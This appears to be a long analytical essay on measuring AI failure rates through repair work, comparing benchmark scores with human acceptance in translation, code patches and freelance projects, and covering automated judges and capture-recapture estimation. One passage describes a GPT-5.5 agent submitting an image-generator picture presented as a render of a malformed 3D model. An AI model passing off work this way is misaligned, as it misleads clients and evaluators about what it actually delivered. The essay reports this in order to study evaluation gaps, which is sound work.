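Edits are also an unreliable guide to quality, partly because people edit good translations too. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), ten specialised translators post-edited documents that mixed human and machine translations, without knowing which was which. They changed the human translations almost as much as the machine ones, and for German to Italian the difference wasn't statistically significant. A fair estimate of machine error would subtract the editing that human translations receive.

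The count also depends on the editor. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), professionals corrected machine translations of the same English texts into Italian and Dutch. The drafts were of similar quality, but the Italian translators working without aids changed about 5 percent of the text and the Dutch ones 14 percent. Each of these groups had only three translators, so personal habits could explain much of the gap.

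AI editors change far more than human editors do. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human editors altered 52 percent of the segments in human drafts, while language models rewrote 87 to 99 percent. An agency that switched to these models for post-editing would see its edit rate jump even if the drafts were as good as before.

A low edit rate can also mean that the editor left faults in. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with experts in language technology, and evaluators rated the experts' versions better on average. The translators' final texts tended to be worse where the machine's draft was worse, which suggests the translators had kept some of its errors.

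### Errors that post-editors leave in

Snover and colleagues encountered this problem in 2006. After their annotators corrected the machine's output, a second group checked the corrected sentences without seeing the original output and changed another 0.63 words per sentence, mostly to fix small slips such as the wrong tense.

To look for more dangerous oversights, Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors in their texts, for example by negating a statement or altering a number. Some translators saw plain text, while others saw highlights on words that might be wrong. Those with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of the planted errors, so the others must have left some in. Yet most translators thought the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

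The experiment doesn't establish why they missed the errors. Bereuter blames fluency, telling the BBC that AI translations now sound so natural that mistakes are much harder to spot. Anyone who reads only the translation won't notice a missing "not", because the sentence is still grammatical. Translators have to compare it with the source to catch the error, and a smooth draft gives them little reason to do so.

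François Yvon, a researcher at the French research agency CNRS, thinks the real breakthrough will come when systems can also show users where their output is uncertain. One set of highlights in *QE4PE* similarly marked the words for which the translation model had the highest uncertainty. It was the only set that covered every planted error in both languages. But several translators found highlights distracting because they often marked text with no errors.

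Translated's figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors post-editors miss. In 2022 the company estimated that machine translation produced about 50 errors per thousand words. Review by a top translator reduced this to about 10, and a second review reduced it to 5. If the reviewers added no errors, the first removed 80 percent of the errors and the second removed half of the rest. These are round numbers from a company that sells such reviews, but few other kinds of repair have any estimate of the share of errors caught.

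Some errors reach publication even when a paid translator has worked on the text. In *Ten thousand translated articles*, an account of the Open Knowledge Association's work, 7804j argues that translating a well-sourced Wikipedia article is efficient because "the sourcing is already done". 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* quotes an editor, Lebleu, who checked the first few of the association's translations on a list and found swapped sources and new, unsourced sentences. Wikipedia's editors then restricted several of the association's translators. Its founder, John Zimmerman, replies that editors have flagged well under 1 percent of its articles, but that figure covers only faults that somebody noticed.

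### How payment affects what gets corrected

Some agencies pay post-editors according to how much they change. Under that rule, the three harmless edits in the table above would earn three times as much as restoring the missing "not", and checking a sentence that turns out to be right would earn nothing. Terribile asks agencies to stop paying this way because it is unfair and may encourage deliberate "overediting". Unnecessary edits, such as replacing "big" with "large", also make the machine translation look worse in the agency's records than it is.

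Other agencies pay by the word at a discount from the normal translation rate. Whether the translator loses out depends on how much faster post-editing is. If it is *s* times as fast as translating from scratch, hourly pay stays the same at a discount of

$$1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

At TranslateMedia, post-editing was 66 percent faster on average, so translators could accept a discount of about 40 percent without losing hourly pay. For English to French, it was 130 percent faster, and they could accept a discount of 57 percent. For English to Swedish, it was 7 percent slower, so any discount would have cut their hourly pay.

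Even the average for one language pair can mislead. English-to-Polish post-editing averaged 18 percent faster than ordinary translation only because of a small number of extremely fast jobs, some of which were probably recording errors. In the other 89 percent of jobs, it was 4 percent slower. A fixed discount based on the average would have underpaid translators for most of these jobs.

Southern reported that clients who order repairs to images and text often underestimate the work too, but a discounted word rate builds the estimate into the price. A translator who gets half the usual rate has to work twice as fast to earn the same. The easiest way to speed up is to read only the translation and fix what sounds wrong. A translator who does that will catch "rest during one hour" but miss the driving advice, so a steep discount probably leads translators to correct style more and meaning less.

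There is some indirect evidence that revisers check post-edited machine translation less carefully. At TranslateMedia, a second linguist revised every text, for the same pay and to the same standard whether or not it had begun as machine translation. Yet revisers worked 38 percent faster on post-edited texts. Terribile suggests that they may have taken less care over work they considered inferior, or that the texts were better or easier, but the data can't separate these explanations.

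### Rates and volume by 2026

In 2022 Translated expected requests for professional translation to grow at least tenfold, and said its payment method had raised translators' earnings by 25 percent on average. But in a survey of translators in Sweden by the union DIK, which Colliander cites, 46 percent said AI was pushing pay down and 36 percent said it had made work harder to find. A third had changed careers or considered it. These answers come from one union's survey and don't measure actual pay rates, but they fit the fall in translation posts on Upwork.

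Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month. *Human Translation Speed 2023* (Slator, 2023) reports that a post-editor can process up to 7,000 words a day, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 when translating unaided. Correcting all of Google's output would take nearly seven million post-editors working at that top speed for 21 days a month. People correct almost none of it, and much of it probably needs no correction, such as a menu that a tourist wants to understand.

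Zimmerman told the BBC that machine translation is now good enough to tempt the whole industry to leave people out. He thinks this is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists, but not for an encyclopaedia. As clients drop the human check, spending on post-editing will fall whether or not the remaining errors are harmless. The texts still sent to post-editors will also tend to be difficult or important, so their edit rate could rise even as machine translation improves overall.

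### What other repair work lacks

HTER and time to edit work as metrics because the task changes little from year to year. The corrected text must always mean what the source text means. Translation software also saves the machine's draft alongside the final version. An agency knows how many words it sent through the machine, including those that needed no changes, so it can calculate edits per word.

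| Repair work | Stable task? | Saved before-and-after pair? | Known volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-editing | Yes | Yes | Yes, within an agency |
| AI-written code | No, because requirements change | Yes | Partly, since some AI code leaves no trace |
| Legal citations | Yes | Sometimes, if the lawyer files a correction | No |
| Office documents | No | Rarely | No |
| Logos and illustrations | No, because each client wants something different | Sometimes, in the repairer's own files | No |

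Of the missing data, pairs of faulty and repaired work are the easiest to collect. A designer who repairs a logo receives the faulty file and sends back a finished one, so a general repair record could include both with little extra work. The designer can't supply the total number of logos generated, because only clients and AI companies could know how many went into use without any repair.

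## Tests that set benchmark scores against acceptance by users

Outside translation, repair records rarely show how much AI work was produced in total. Researchers can get around this by giving AI models a fixed number of tasks, grading the results with a program, and then showing the same results to someone who would have to use them or who judges them as a client would. Work that passes the program's grading but that the person does not accept is an escaped failure, and the researchers know the total number of attempts.

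### Code that passes its tests but not its reviewers

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known programming benchmark, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, each based on a reported issue that the project later fixed. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests on the patched code. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the pass-to-pass tests passed before and should still pass. A patch that passes both sets counts as correct, even if it duplicates code that already exists elsewhere in the project.

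METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test-based grading with human review. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38 percent of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its attempts and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the main function wrong.

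The researchers also estimated how long a person would need to make each attempt mergeable, the closest programming equivalent to translators' editing time. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 attempts and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, so the other 11 averaged about 48 minutes. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so even the patches that passed still left about a third of the work on average. The repair times are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects, and four patches is a tiny sample.

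METR (2026) later ran a larger study on SWE-bench Verified with people who could have merged the code. Four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI patches from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Reviewers evidently differ, or change their minds, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 before comparing it with the test score.

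On that adjusted scale, maintainers' acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps are enough to recover the averages behind them. If *a* is the share of attempts that passed the tests and *m* the share that maintainers would merge,

$$a - m = 34.9, \qquad a - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2$$

This gives *a* ≈ 58 percent and *m* ≈ 23 percent, or 33 percent on the adjusted scale. The tests rejected about 42 percent of attempts, and the maintainers would have rejected another 35 percent. The tests therefore caught 42 / (42 + 35), or about 55 percent, of the patches that maintainers would not merge, a measure software testers call the defect detection percentage. Adjusting for the maintainers' strictness towards human code raises it to 64 percent.

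The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human code could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points, smaller than the unadjusted gap.

For each patch they rejected, maintainers said whether the main reason was that it didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Automatic grading would have recorded a large improvement, even though maintainers would have rejected about as many patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, so better models also reduce this kind of fault.

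METR does not present the result as a limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after review. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the AI patches look better. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that a project's tests may require one particular solution because they were written to check a specific change. METR's maintainers reviewed rejected patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

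Scores are now far higher. Digital Applied (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at 95.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks are flawed, so the benchmark can measure almost no further improvement. If maintainers still rejected passing patches as often as METR found, Fable 5's adjusted acceptance rate would be about 55 percent. The true figure is probably higher, since code quality was already improving in 2025, but only new reviews could establish it.

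### Real freelance projects with human judges

The Remote Labor Index relies on people to judge all the work, because no test suite can determine whether an animation or a floor plan is good enough. The index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 experienced Upwork freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of 41 dollars each. After several rounds of review, they had 240 projects, including a few dozen from other sources. Each consists of a brief, the files the professional worked from, and the finished deliverable. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars.

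An evaluator compares the AI's deliverable with the professional's and decides whether "a reasonable client" would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first but dropped them because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

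The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every deliverable failed. Two people who each accepted 2.5 percent of the work at random would agree 95 percent of the time. Comparisons between two AI deliverables give better evidence, since evaluators agreed in 57 percent of cases, against 33 percent by chance.

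At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5 percent of projects. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults in roughly 400 evaluations, often finding more than one in the same deliverable:

| Fault in 2025 deliverables | Share affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | An 8-second video where the client wanted 8 minutes |
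| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes between views |

These resemble the faults that freelance repairers describe, except in logos. Repairers fix many blurred logos, but Mazeika and colleagues list logos among the few projects on which AI matched professionals. Evaluators opened the files on a web platform and took 11 minutes on average, so they may have missed faults that appear only in print.

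The 2025 results no longer describe the best models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In July, Clark (2026) gave Fable 5's figure as 16.1 percent in *Import AI 464*. The best result has risen from about 6 projects in 240 to 38 in under a year. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable.

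Part of the rise comes from a better setup. The newer models ran on a computer with over 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticised each draft, and the first kept revising until the critic accepted the draft or the project reached its spending limit, which was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. If Fable 5 had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), not counting the time people would need to find the acceptable ones. The actual cost was lower because most projects stayed under the limit.

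Clients also couldn't use a project's length to tell which jobs were safe to give a model, because the models' success rate did not fall as projects got longer. Models can finish some work in minutes that takes a professional hours, such as digital art, but they still can't transcribe a piece of music.

With an automation rate of 15.8 percent, about 84 percent of AI deliverables fall short of the index's standard, but some of these could still be useful. Some would need only a small repair, and some clients would accept slightly worse work at a much lower price. The index also has no equivalent of METR's 68 percent, because its developers did not have a second professional attempt each project. Evaluators would presumably reject some human work too if they compared one freelancer's animation with another's.

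### When an AI does the judging

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated one. This agent opens and inspects both deliverables, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The developers adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, then tried it on two new ones.

| Model | Human judges accepted | Automated judge accepted | Minimum share of its acceptances that people rejected |
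|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column assumes that the automated judge accepted everything that people accepted. If it rejected some of that work, more of its acceptances were wrong than the column shows. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer decide which of two models is better, but a client who relied on it to approve deliverables would receive more bad ones than good.

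One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how the error can arise. The client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The agent supplied a malformed 3D model with no surface textures and an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. Only someone who opened the model in the right software would notice that the picture did not come from it. A busy client could easily approve the picture and leave a builder to discover the problem.

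Automated judges may improve as models get better at operating software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, up from 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the agents that produce the work will improve too, and the judge was wrong on new models even though it had been accurate on old ones, so its developers would need new human verdicts for every generation of models.

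### Office work at a professional standard

OpenAI's *GDPval* gives a much more favourable picture of AI at work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks, based on their own jobs in 44 occupations across the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that the best models were approaching the experts in the quality of their deliverables. They published this in October 2025, the same month that the Remote Labor Index put the best agent at 2.5 percent.

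Both results can be right because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as common to many professions, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Their own index uses entire projects and includes much more design, video and architecture. A law firm that wants a memo and a studio that wants an animation would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about the same models, and both could have cited a benchmark of real work.

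Better scores on such tests don't show how well a model will do when a user leaves out information it needs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. In the Remote Labor Index, the professional who completed the project supplied the brief and the files, so someone who knew what the job required had made sure nothing was missing. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when they had more context, which suggests that real users who provide less will get worse results.

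Epoch AI tried to include this difficulty by testing models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held them to the standard it expects of people. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent on Epoch's scoring criteria.

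Newer models came out within weeks. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of general capability, but none of the six met the standard for an employee. This is the most recent evidence of its kind, though it comes from 11 tasks at one organisation, and staff may be strict when they grade a possible replacement. A model that averages 65 percent could also still be a lot of help, for example to an editor who knows which parts of its draft to fix.

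### Right once, or right every time

Kelly and colleagues took the opposite approach with *Humanity's First Exam*, a test made up of simple questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four closely related questions. A model answers each question six times, and its reliability score for a family is the chance that four answers picked at random for each question, 16 in all, are all correct. A model that gets one of its 24 answers wrong is right 96 percent of the time but scores only 33 percent for the family.

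| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (ranked twelfth) | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five average 86 percent on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra does better than it would if its errors were random. If each answer had an independent 97.8 percent chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 70 percent of the time. Its errors fall on a few questions that it gets wrong on nearly every run. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall comes from such persistent errors and the other half from questions that a model gets right on some runs and wrong on others.

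Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a small group of earlier models had failed, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday work. Individual human raters, working without tools, answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, below the single-try scores of the top five models. Nobody tested the raters repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 percent.

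The results also depend on how much reasoning the user pays for. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the strict measure falls from 92.4 to 74.3 percent at its low-effort setting. A company may quote the higher score even if its product uses the low-effort setting.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a position. This may matter for repair, because an agent can't remove a sixth finger from a book illustration if it doesn't detect it. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues likewise traced many failures to agents that couldn't check their own visual work.

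### What a small failure rate does to a hundred deliverables

Suppose a shop publishes 100 AI-written product pages a month, and each has a probability *p* of containing a serious fault, independently of the others. The chance that at least one page is faulty is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. If someone spends five minutes checking each page and misses nothing, they spend 5/*p* minutes on average for each fault they find.

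| Failure rate per page | Expected faults in 100 pages | Chance of at least one | Checking time per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 98% | 2.1 hours |
| 2% | 2 | 87% | 4.2 hours |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 39% | 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% | 83 hours |

A rise from 98 to 99.5 percent removes three-quarters of the faults, though it looks like a small gain on a leaderboard. At 99.5 percent, the shop still has a 39 percent chance of publishing at least one faulty page that month. To have a 95 percent chance of a month without any, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 1,950. If the faults cluster because the model always mishandles one kind of product, the expected number of faulty pages stays the same, but more months will have none and the bad months will have more.

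The last column suggests why people stop checking. Four hours of reading per fault may be worth it for a shop that sells medicines, but few shops would spend 17 hours to catch one wrong measurement on a page about curtains. Once a shop stops checking, every remaining fault reaches customers. If 2 percent of pages have a fault, a checker who catches 80 percent of them (roughly the rate Translated's figures imply for its top reviewers) lets through 0.4 faults per 100 pages. If 0.5 percent have a fault and nobody checks, customers see 0.5 faults per 100 pages. A model that fails a quarter as often can therefore lead to slightly more deployment failures.

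### Which repaired faults do benchmarks cover?

The table below sorts the main faults in the repair records by how they most likely reached users: nobody tested the task, the grader did not check the relevant property, the model occasionally failed, or people knew about the weakness but nobody checked the output.

| Repaired fault | Most likely route | Do current benchmarks test it? | Confidence in the placement |
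|---|---|---|---|
| Files unfit for printing | Grader did not check | Hardly; human judges mostly see the work on a screen | Fairly high |
| Inconsistency across images | Known weakness, output unchecked | Yes, in the Remote Labor Index | Moderate; tests that grade single pictures would miss it |
| Missing access control | Grader did not check | Not in ordinary functional tests, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end work | High for the tests, lower for the route, since Lovable had warned of the general risk |
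| Code that is hard to maintain | Grader did not check | Partly, in newer tests | High, because maintainers reviewed code that had passed |
| Fabricated citations | Known weakness, output unchecked | Yes, for years | High |
| Misrepresented sources | Grader did not check | Partly, in a few experiments | Moderate; nobody knows how many go unnoticed |
| Missing context | Nobody tested the task | Rarely; Epoch AI's staff tasks come closest | Moderate; the evidence is mostly surveys |

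None of the seven faults is classed as an occasional lapse, probably for lack of evidence. To identify a lapse, someone has to run the same prompt again and see whether the fault disappears, but a repairer usually receives only the faulty file. The extra fingers in the tarot deck may well be an occasional lapse.

Benchmark builders can fairly reply that the criticism applies mostly to older tests. GDPval's tasks come from experienced professionals, and the Remote Labor Index uses human judges and real deliverables. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page also links to newer leaderboards for refactoring, test writing and work with a human in the loop, which address some of METR's complaints about code. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that even the best model scored just 12 percent on another new benchmark at its launch in November. Fourteen specialist partners helped make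 that benchmark's 206 tasks, in fields such as law, finance and chip design, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Users of these tests are unlikely to overestimate AI.

Expert grading closes much of the gap when the fault is visible in the finished work, such as a house that changes from one view to the next. It helps less with faults that appear after grading. A print shop may later find that a file is blurry, a programmer may struggle with the code months afterward, or a stranger may query the database. Benchmark builders can test for some of these faults by adding a step, such as printing the file or attacking the application. The Remote Labor Index understandably omits work that takes a long time to evaluate.

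Lapses are hard to measure with expert-graded tests because grading takes so long. With three evaluators who each spend 11.4 minutes on a deliverable, one model's 240 projects take about 137 hours to judge. Judging sixteen attempts at each project, the number Kelly and colleagues' strict measure covers, would take nearly 2,200 hours. Automated judges would make this practical, but the one for the Remote Labor Index accepted more than twice as much work as people did.

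Missing context may be the hardest fault to include in a benchmark, because test writers try to make their briefs complete. They could deliberately omit a detail, such as a baker's plan to print a logo on bags, and give credit to a model that asks where the logo will appear.

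## Whether repair demand can measure deployment failure

Researchers who grade a fixed number of attempts can calculate a failure rate, but their tests cover a few hundred tasks at most. Freelancers, courts and print shops handle far more work, and nobody selected it for being easy to grade. Their repairs could be a valuable measure of how often AI fails if there were a way to infer the number of faults from the number of repairs.

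### From faulty work to repair listings

The number of repair listings on a freelance platform is roughly

$$L = N \times f \times d \times r \times p$$

Here *N* is the number of AI-assisted deliverables, *f* is the share that are faulty, *d* is the share of faults that are noticed, *r* is the share of noticed faults sent out for paid repair, and *p* is the share of those repair jobs that clients post on the platform in question.

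Suppose people make a million logos with AI and 10 percent are faulty. The owners notice half of the faulty logos, pay to repair 4 percent of those, and post a quarter of the repair jobs on one platform. The platform then has 500 listings, compared with 100,000 faulty logos. If owners noticed 60 percent instead of half, there would be 600 listings, even though the AI's fault rate was the same.

Freelancer.com's 87 percent rise in repair listings could therefore have come about in very different ways. The table below uses invented inputs and holds all other factors constant.

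| What happened to the AI | AI-assisted work | Failure rate | Detection rate | Listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It improved | × 2.5 | × 0.75 | × 1 | × 1.875 |
| It got worse | × 1.5 | × 1.25 | × 1 | × 1.875 |
| It failed as often, but less visibly | × 2.5 | × 1 | × 0.75 | × 1.875 |

The number of listings can't show which row is true. That requires measuring the other factors separately, starting with the amount of AI-assisted work.

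### Dividing by the amount of use

People who study AI incidents have the same difficulty. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much AI is used, and how much harm each use causes. They estimate harm and use separately for two periods and compare the trends.

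The paper's main example estimates how many conversations about suicide or self-harm US users had with chatbots, and how many of those included a bad response. Conversations with a bad response rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the total rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from 60 to 33 percent, while the number of people at risk grew.

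Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's published shares of undesired responses, which they applied to every company's chatbot. The fall in the rate therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own measurements. Without those figures, the researchers would have had no good estimate of the rate, and nobody publishes similar figures for logos or legal briefs.

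In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure AI incidents relative to use, similar to road deaths per mile driven. They combined news reports, lawsuits and moderation data from two AI companies into an index of incidents, and user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending into an index of use. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the use index 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80 percent.

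The direction of the result held in 44 of the 45 variants tested, but its size is uncertain. Estimated growth in use ranges from 15-fold to 34-fold, depending on which single measure of use is left out. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about an eighth.

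Applying the same correction to repairs would require a count of the deliverables that Freelancer.com's clients made with AI, which nobody has. Use in this index grew about 4.5-fold a year, and 1.87 divided by 4.5 is 0.42, which would mean that repair listings per unit of AI use had fallen by more than half. But most chatbot messages produce nothing that a freelancer could repair, and these clients may have increased their use of AI much more slowly than the world as a whole.

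### What else changes the number of repairs

A user who dislikes an AI-generated logo can keep generating new ones for almost nothing until one looks right. As generation gets cheaper and faster, users will probably discard more faulty work, and repairers will mostly receive work that is hard to replace, such as a long program or a hundred matching tarot cards. Repair listings could then fall even if the share of faulty first attempts stayed the same.

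Users also give better models harder work. If nine tasks in ten are easy, a model that fails on 10 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones has an overall failure rate of 13 percent. Suppose a new version fails on only 5 percent of easy tasks and 30 percent of hard ones, so users give it more hard tasks. If those become 60 percent of the total, the overall rate rises to 20 percent (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30), although the model improved at both kinds of task.

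Repair demand also depends on price. A client might pay 15 dollars to have a crooked caption straightened but live with it if the fix costs 60 dollars. In the jobs most exposed to AI, cheaper freelancers were winning 7.9 percent more contracts by the end of Siddiq and Zhang's study, according to UCLA Anderson Review. If repair fees are falling in the same way, repair listings could rise without any change in the faults.

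AI systems also do some of the repairs, and not only in code. Someone with a picture of a six-fingered hand can ask a newer image generator to remove the extra finger, and that repair doesn't appear in a platform's listings.

Changes in vocabulary, by contrast, inflate keyword counts. Counting jobs by type of work would avoid some of this problem. Guillaud notes that Freelancer.com's annual report shows finishing work growing strongly at the expense of creative work. A count of finishing jobs depends less on whether clients mention AI, although it presumably includes jobs to finish work made by people.

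### How repairs can fall while harm grows

The detection rate causes the most serious distortion. In this invented example, AI becomes more reliable, but the remaining faults are harder to see. In both years, owners seek repairs for half of the faults they notice.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted deliverables | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Faulty | 1,000 (10%) | 1,600 (8%) |
| Noticed | 800 (80%) | 640 (40%) |
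| Repaired | 400 | 320 |
| Unnoticed | 200 | 960 |

Repairs fall by a fifth while unnoticed faults grow almost fivefold. Some of those faults will be harmless, but if the average one does as much damage as before, their total damage grows almost fivefold too. A platform would report falling demand for repair, and a journalist could easily conclude that AI had stopped making mistakes. A similar shift may explain part of the 2026 fall in court decisions on fake citations, if lawyers' errors have moved from invented cases to misdescribed ones.

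Companies that monitor their own AI systems can miss failures in the same way. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), monitoring failures account for 10 percent of the labelled incidents. The true share is probably higher, because a broken monitor sets off no alarm and users' complaints rarely lead back to it.

Checking a random sample of the work that nobody has complained about is the way to find such faults. In the example, a perfect checker who read 200 of those deliverables would find about four faults in the first year and ten in the second. The sample is small, but the number of faults found in it changes in the right direction, unlike the repair count.

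### Subtracting the errors people made before AI

Some corrections would have been necessary without AI. If an organisation kept records from before it adopted AI, it can subtract the old correction rate from the new one, as the auditors of scientific references did. With *b* as the old rate, *u* as the new one and *s* as the share of current work that involves AI, the rate for AI-assisted work is

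$$f_{AI} = b + \frac{u - b}{s}$$

Suppose a magazine corrected 30 of 2,000 articles in the year before its writers began using AI, or 1.5 percent. It now publishes 3,000 articles a year, uses AI for 40 percent of them, and corrects 75, or 2.5 percent. Corrections rose by 45, but 15 of those came from publishing more articles. The other 30 are the excess, and the estimated correction rate for AI-assisted articles is 1.5 + 1.0/0.4 = 4 percent.

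With numbers this small, chance matters a lot. The 95 percent confidence interval for the one-point excess is about 0.2 to 1.8 points, so the rate for AI-assisted articles could be from about 2 to 6 percent.

This calculation assumes that articles written without AI still need corrections 1.5 percent of the time and that readers are equally likely to notice errors in both years. If the magazine also hired a fact-checker to look at old articles, the fact-checker would find more errors, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the extra corrections to AI. The result is also a net figure, because some writers use AI to catch errors such as misspelled names, and the corrections they avoid offset some of the errors that AI adds.

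### Estimating unseen faults from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many faults everyone missed. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts that ecologists developed it to count animals and that software inspectors have long used it for defects, treating each inspector's findings as one catch.

Suppose two editors check the same 500 AI-written reports without consulting each other. Ana finds 40 faulty reports, Ben finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's faulty reports, so he probably finds about half of all faulty reports, and his 30 suggest a total of 60:

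$$\hat{F} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Between them they found 50, so about 10 faulty reports remain. A common correction for small numbers, Chapman's formula, gives almost the same total:

$$\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{41 \times 31}{21} - 1 \approx 59.5$$

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out the conditions for estimating a population's size from two lists. If two editors each list the faulty reports they find, the set of faulty reports must stay the same, each must be equally easy to find, the editors must work independently, and nobody may confuse one report with another.

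Ben's list is not independent of Ana's if he reads her notes first. If his list still has 30 reports but 28 of them now match hers, the estimate drops to 43, of which the editors have found 42. They would conclude that almost nothing was missing, even though only Ben's method had changed.

Subtle faults cause the same error even when editors don't copy each other. Suppose a text has 50 obvious faults and 50 subtle ones, and each of two editors finds 80 percent of the obvious faults and 10 percent of the subtle ones. Each editor then lists about 45 faults, and about 32 or 33 appear on both lists. Capture-recapture gives an estimate of about 62 faults, though there are 100. The method therefore does worst on faults that nearly everyone misses, which matter most here.

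False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate, because two editors are less likely to flag the same good item than the same bad one. If half the items on Ben's list are false alarms, the estimate doubles. Software that flags many good citations would therefore produce a poor second list unless someone checked each warning.

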